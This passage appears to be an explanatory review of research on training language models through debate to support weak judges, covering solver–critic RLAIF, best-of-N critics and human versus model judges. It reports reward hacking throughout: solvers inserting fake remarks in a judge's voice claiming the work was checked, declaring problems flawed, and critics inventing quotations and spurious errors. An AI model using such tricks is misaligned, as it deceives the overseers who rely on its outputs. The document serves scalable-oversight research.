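In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first clear gain. They gave two copies of an 8B Llama model a short story, a question about it and two possible answers, and assigned one answer to each copy. Each copy wrote an opening speech, then a second speech in which it could respond to its opponent. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw none of the story except the passages the debaters quoted.

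During training, the model wrote two versions of a speech and played out the debate from each. It then learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side, regardless of which answer was correct. The trained model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher when the trained model debated itself than when the starting version did. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer with no opponent. Training made the consultant more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

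Little of the gain seems to come from debaters exposing each other's errors, which is what the theory of debate relies on. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over checkpoints, for each set of material the judge read.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
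| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge reading a case for both answers. Judges were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and couldn't reply to the other. The most visible change with training was that debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. That helps a judge who can't read the story, but it may not help one who has all the evidence and struggles to assess it.

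The debaters also couldn't choose which answer to defend, and half had to defend the wrong one. So the experiment couldn't test whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### A solver and a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.) A single model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both sides:

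1. The solver reasons privately about a problem, then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the solver's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic gets the rest, so if six verdicts favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

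The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. It solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, so a weaker model supervises a stronger one for most of the training.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the solver's first answer after training. The critic exists to make the training reward more accurate, and it may even lie as long as the solver ends up giving better answers.

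Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, an answer checker replaced the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems left out of training.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
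| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, while the upper limit comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but say this is overconfident because several attempts at the same problem are not independent.

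The critic matters more after the peak. Without one, accuracy soon began to fall, while with one it stayed near its highest level for the rest of training. A developer who has the true answers can stop a run at its peak. A developer who doesn't have them can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so would probably lose much more than two points by training without a critic.

### How the solver fooled the judge

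When a system raises its measured reward without doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here the judge accepts $a$ right solutions and $b$ wrong ones, and rejects $c$ right ones and $d$ wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

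Suppose a solver gets 75 problems out of 100 right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right solutions and 5 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.73. If the solver then learns some tricks, so that the judge accepts 74 of the right solutions and 20 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.34. The solver's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although it solves no more problems than before.

This is much like what happened without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's coefficient fell. The solver had learned to add remarks to its solutions in the voice of the judge or an opponent, as though someone had already checked the work. It did this in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words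 to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same tricks. The critic often pointed out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge went through the solution more carefully.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the solver had to write its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

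Reward hacking also sped up when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that tricks that fool the judge on one problem tend to work on others, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a solver tricks that it uses on all the others.

### Keeping the critic from winning everything

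Adding a critic creates a second player that can exploit the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in early runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones, the judge is badly misled, but the solver can still learn because right solutions get a higher reward on average. If the critic wins every time, every solution gets zero reward and the solver has nothing to learn from. The critic can do even more harm if it is better at discrediting right solutions than wrong ones, because training then rewards mistakes.

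Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, which they set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. All three limits gave similar results, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think debate training will by default lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A drawback of the word limits is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

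Even with the limit, many critiques were crude. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. In one version, the critic was instructed to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because it got no reward for conceding.

The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable, much as smaller steps slowed the players' outward spiral in the earlier example of matching pennies. This complicates the comparison with the judge alone. The solver learned at a lower rate and from only half of each batch, so it changed more slowly and had less opportunity to discover tricks. Slower learning probably doesn't explain the whole result, because with a critic, accuracy levelled off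 after about 40% of the run and then held steady. If debate had only slowed learning, accuracy should have started to fall after that point. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would test this more directly.

### When critics misled the judge anyway

In 2026, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, with a less comforting result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse as training went on.

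Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues started with a 30B version of Qwen3 that could already solve most of the problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), to leave it room to improve. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

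The difficulty of the problems could well matter. If a critic sees few real errors, getting better at finding them does little to raise its reward, so persuading the judge is the easier way to raise it. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critics exploited the judge even on hard problems when their critiques could be any length. This stopped only when the team also restricted what the critics could write.

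### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

To test a wider gap between solver and judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. The solver then exploited the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a single critique. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

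When the weakened judge read a single critique, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver was allowed to reply, it used capital letters and accusations. The judge nevertheless paid more attention to the mathematics after the third turn, and the solver's first answers improved. The training is therefore useful if developers keep only the first answer, but the debates were far from the honest exchange that Irving and colleagues imagined.

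In another test, the solver was instructed to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes revealing this by mentioning the instruction. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. But when the critic was instructed to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, although the solver still improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a dishonest habit acquired in training.

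True criticism was also hard to teach through debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment tried to study these effects more cheaply by replacing training with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many candidates and a rule favours those the judge scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This cost about $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs.

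If the solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (50) by the judge's score, the chance that the best of $n$ random draws is the one with rank $r$ is

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n$$

With one draw, every solution has a 2% chance. With ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance and the top five together have 65%. Raising the number of draws, $n$, therefore simulates stronger training. The team could raise $n$ separately for the solver and the critic, whereas strengthening them separately is difficult in an ordinary training run.

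On the programming questions, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, as in reward hacking. Adding a critique reversed this. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed accuracy in any of the three areas. Replies to the critic helped with programming and puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs. A comment under the post reports that averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest added little in most cases.

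One of the team's examples shows that a more damaging critique isn't necessarily more accurate. A program used a formula to predict how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a certain network. An ordinary critique contained no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. According to a stronger critique, the formula gave 6 for three points in a row, starting in the middle, when the true average was 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The critique was right that the formula was wrong, but the true average is 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average.

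These results suggest that an untrained critic may be enough. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training a solver against a fixed critic worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse. The difference may come from how long the solver has to adapt. Best-of-N chooses among answers the model would already give to one question. In a long training run, a solver can find a trick that gets past a fixed critic and learn to use it on every question. The Arcadia team notes that its method can't detect this kind of learning. The team also tested few questions, and its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

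### When a critique helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's verdicts without training any models. A model stronger than the judge attempted programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from coloured grids. In the debates, a second copy of that model stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that position. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its own answer with no critic.

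They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. They also examined how often judges with correct verdicts had worked through the solution themselves instead of just summarising the debaters.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checks the work, no critic | Judge checks the work, with critic |
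|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the last two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to rely on. With only five pairs, these two conditions are hard to separate from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al., 2026) adds a mathematics test and describes the condition more simply, as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The prompt's wording also affects the size of the gain. A simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain from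 14.0 points to 7.3.

For the three successful pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. This error matters most in training because it rewards the model for its mistake. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, as in the reading experiment. But Elasky and colleagues note that extra rounds might still help in training, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge.

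### People and models as judges

Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so model judges would give most of them. If people respond to debates differently than these models do, results with model judges may be weak evidence of how well debate would support human oversight.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared the two. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, one assigned the true statement and the other a false one. Neither copy had been trained to debate. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading three short speeches from each side. The experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

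The 507 people were split among five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (percentages consistent with a group of 92). Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate afterward produced no measurable improvement.

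The model judges' results were mixed. The table gives those for judges to whom the team had not assigned any beliefs in advance.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (half with a false general belief) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
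| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, because GPT-5.2 did correct some of its judgements. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did so in a separate test in which their instructions gave them initial beliefs that were true or false. Most of the models also started out far more accurate than the human judges, which left them less room to improve. Even after getting worse, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the human judges.

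The human result is encouraging but modest, since debate raised people's accuracy from below chance (50%) to slightly above it. A judge who is right 58% of the time can still provide a usable reward, as long as the errors are random and a trained debater couldn't learn to exploit them. The people in this study judged only debaters that had never practised on them. Arnesen and colleagues offer some reassurance about model judges, because the debaters that did best with their own judge also did best with another model, GPT-4o. The consultants' success carried over much less reliably.

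### Did the debaters cycle?

Arnesen and colleagues matched every checkpoint against every other and turned the results into Elo ratings, which rose with training. But their method left little room for cycling, which needs opponents that keep adapting to each other. They produced new debates only twice, and each time they restarted training from the original model on all the debates collected so far. The checkpoints they compared all came from the last of these runs, which used a fixed set of debates.

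In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the solver and critic adapted to each other continuously. Because a steady win rate can hide changes on both sides, the team also paired solvers and critics from points in the run up to 5% of its length apart. The solver kept improving against fixed critics until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic kept improving against fixed solvers until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycling.

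This is reasonable evidence against fast or dramatic cycles, because in such a cycle each new version would keep beating slightly older opponents. A slow cycle would be harder to see. For example, if the players in matching pennies circle halfway between the equilibrium and the edge, and one lap takes the last 60% of the run, then moving a player forward by 5% of the run would raise its win rate against a fixed opponent by only about three percentage points on average. Ordinary noise could hide a gain that small. A better test would pair late solvers with much earlier critics, and late critics with much earlier solvers.

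Stable accuracy shows that the solver kept giving good answers to problems like those in training, which is the kind of progress that matters for using the model. But it is only weak evidence about the contest between the players, because the critic could cycle through rhetorical tricks without changing which problems the solver gets right.

It also doesn't test the cycle that worried Irving and colleagues, in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies. Even at its best, the solver was wrong on about a quarter of problems, so the critic always had real errors to find. The risk would be greater with a solver that was almost always right.

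None of these experiments trained a new adversary against a debater whose training was complete, which is the test that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. The closest experiments trained a critic on the true answers, but that critic faced an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash as the solver and was rewarded for the correct verdict rather than for winning. The Arcadia team also searched for weaknesses by selecting the most damaging of several critiques, but this method can only choose among critiques that the model already writes.

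Since developers would keep only the solver's answers, the most important adversary would be a new solver. Developers could freeze the trained critic and the judge, then train a solver from a different starting model solely to win. If its reward rose while its accuracy fell, it would have found errors that the critic can't expose. The poor results with fixed critics suggest this could happen. Those critics had no debate training, though, so a trained critic might take longer to exploit.

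### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues could check the solver's answers independently because the problems were mathematical. They left this check out of the rewards in the debate runs, but used it to see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit and held up with one. Without such a check, as when judging whether a research plan is sound, developers could still notice a critic winning every debate, but they might miss a balanced contest in which both sides were misleading the judge. The settings that worked for competition problems may also not carry over to such questions.

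Mathematical errors are also unusually definite, so a critic can point to a wrong step and a capable judge can check it. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions. But their test was harder than necessary in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was valid. A flawed step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

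These debates also didn't use the recursive rules that theorists designed for arguments too long to check. The solver wrote one solution, and the judge could read all of it. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, did train language models under the prover–estimator rules on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

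For questions without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training a smaller model with a weak judge and measuring its progress with a stronger judge that takes no part in training. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weak judge. A trick that fools both judges would still look like progress, and such tricks are more likely if the judges come from the same family of models.
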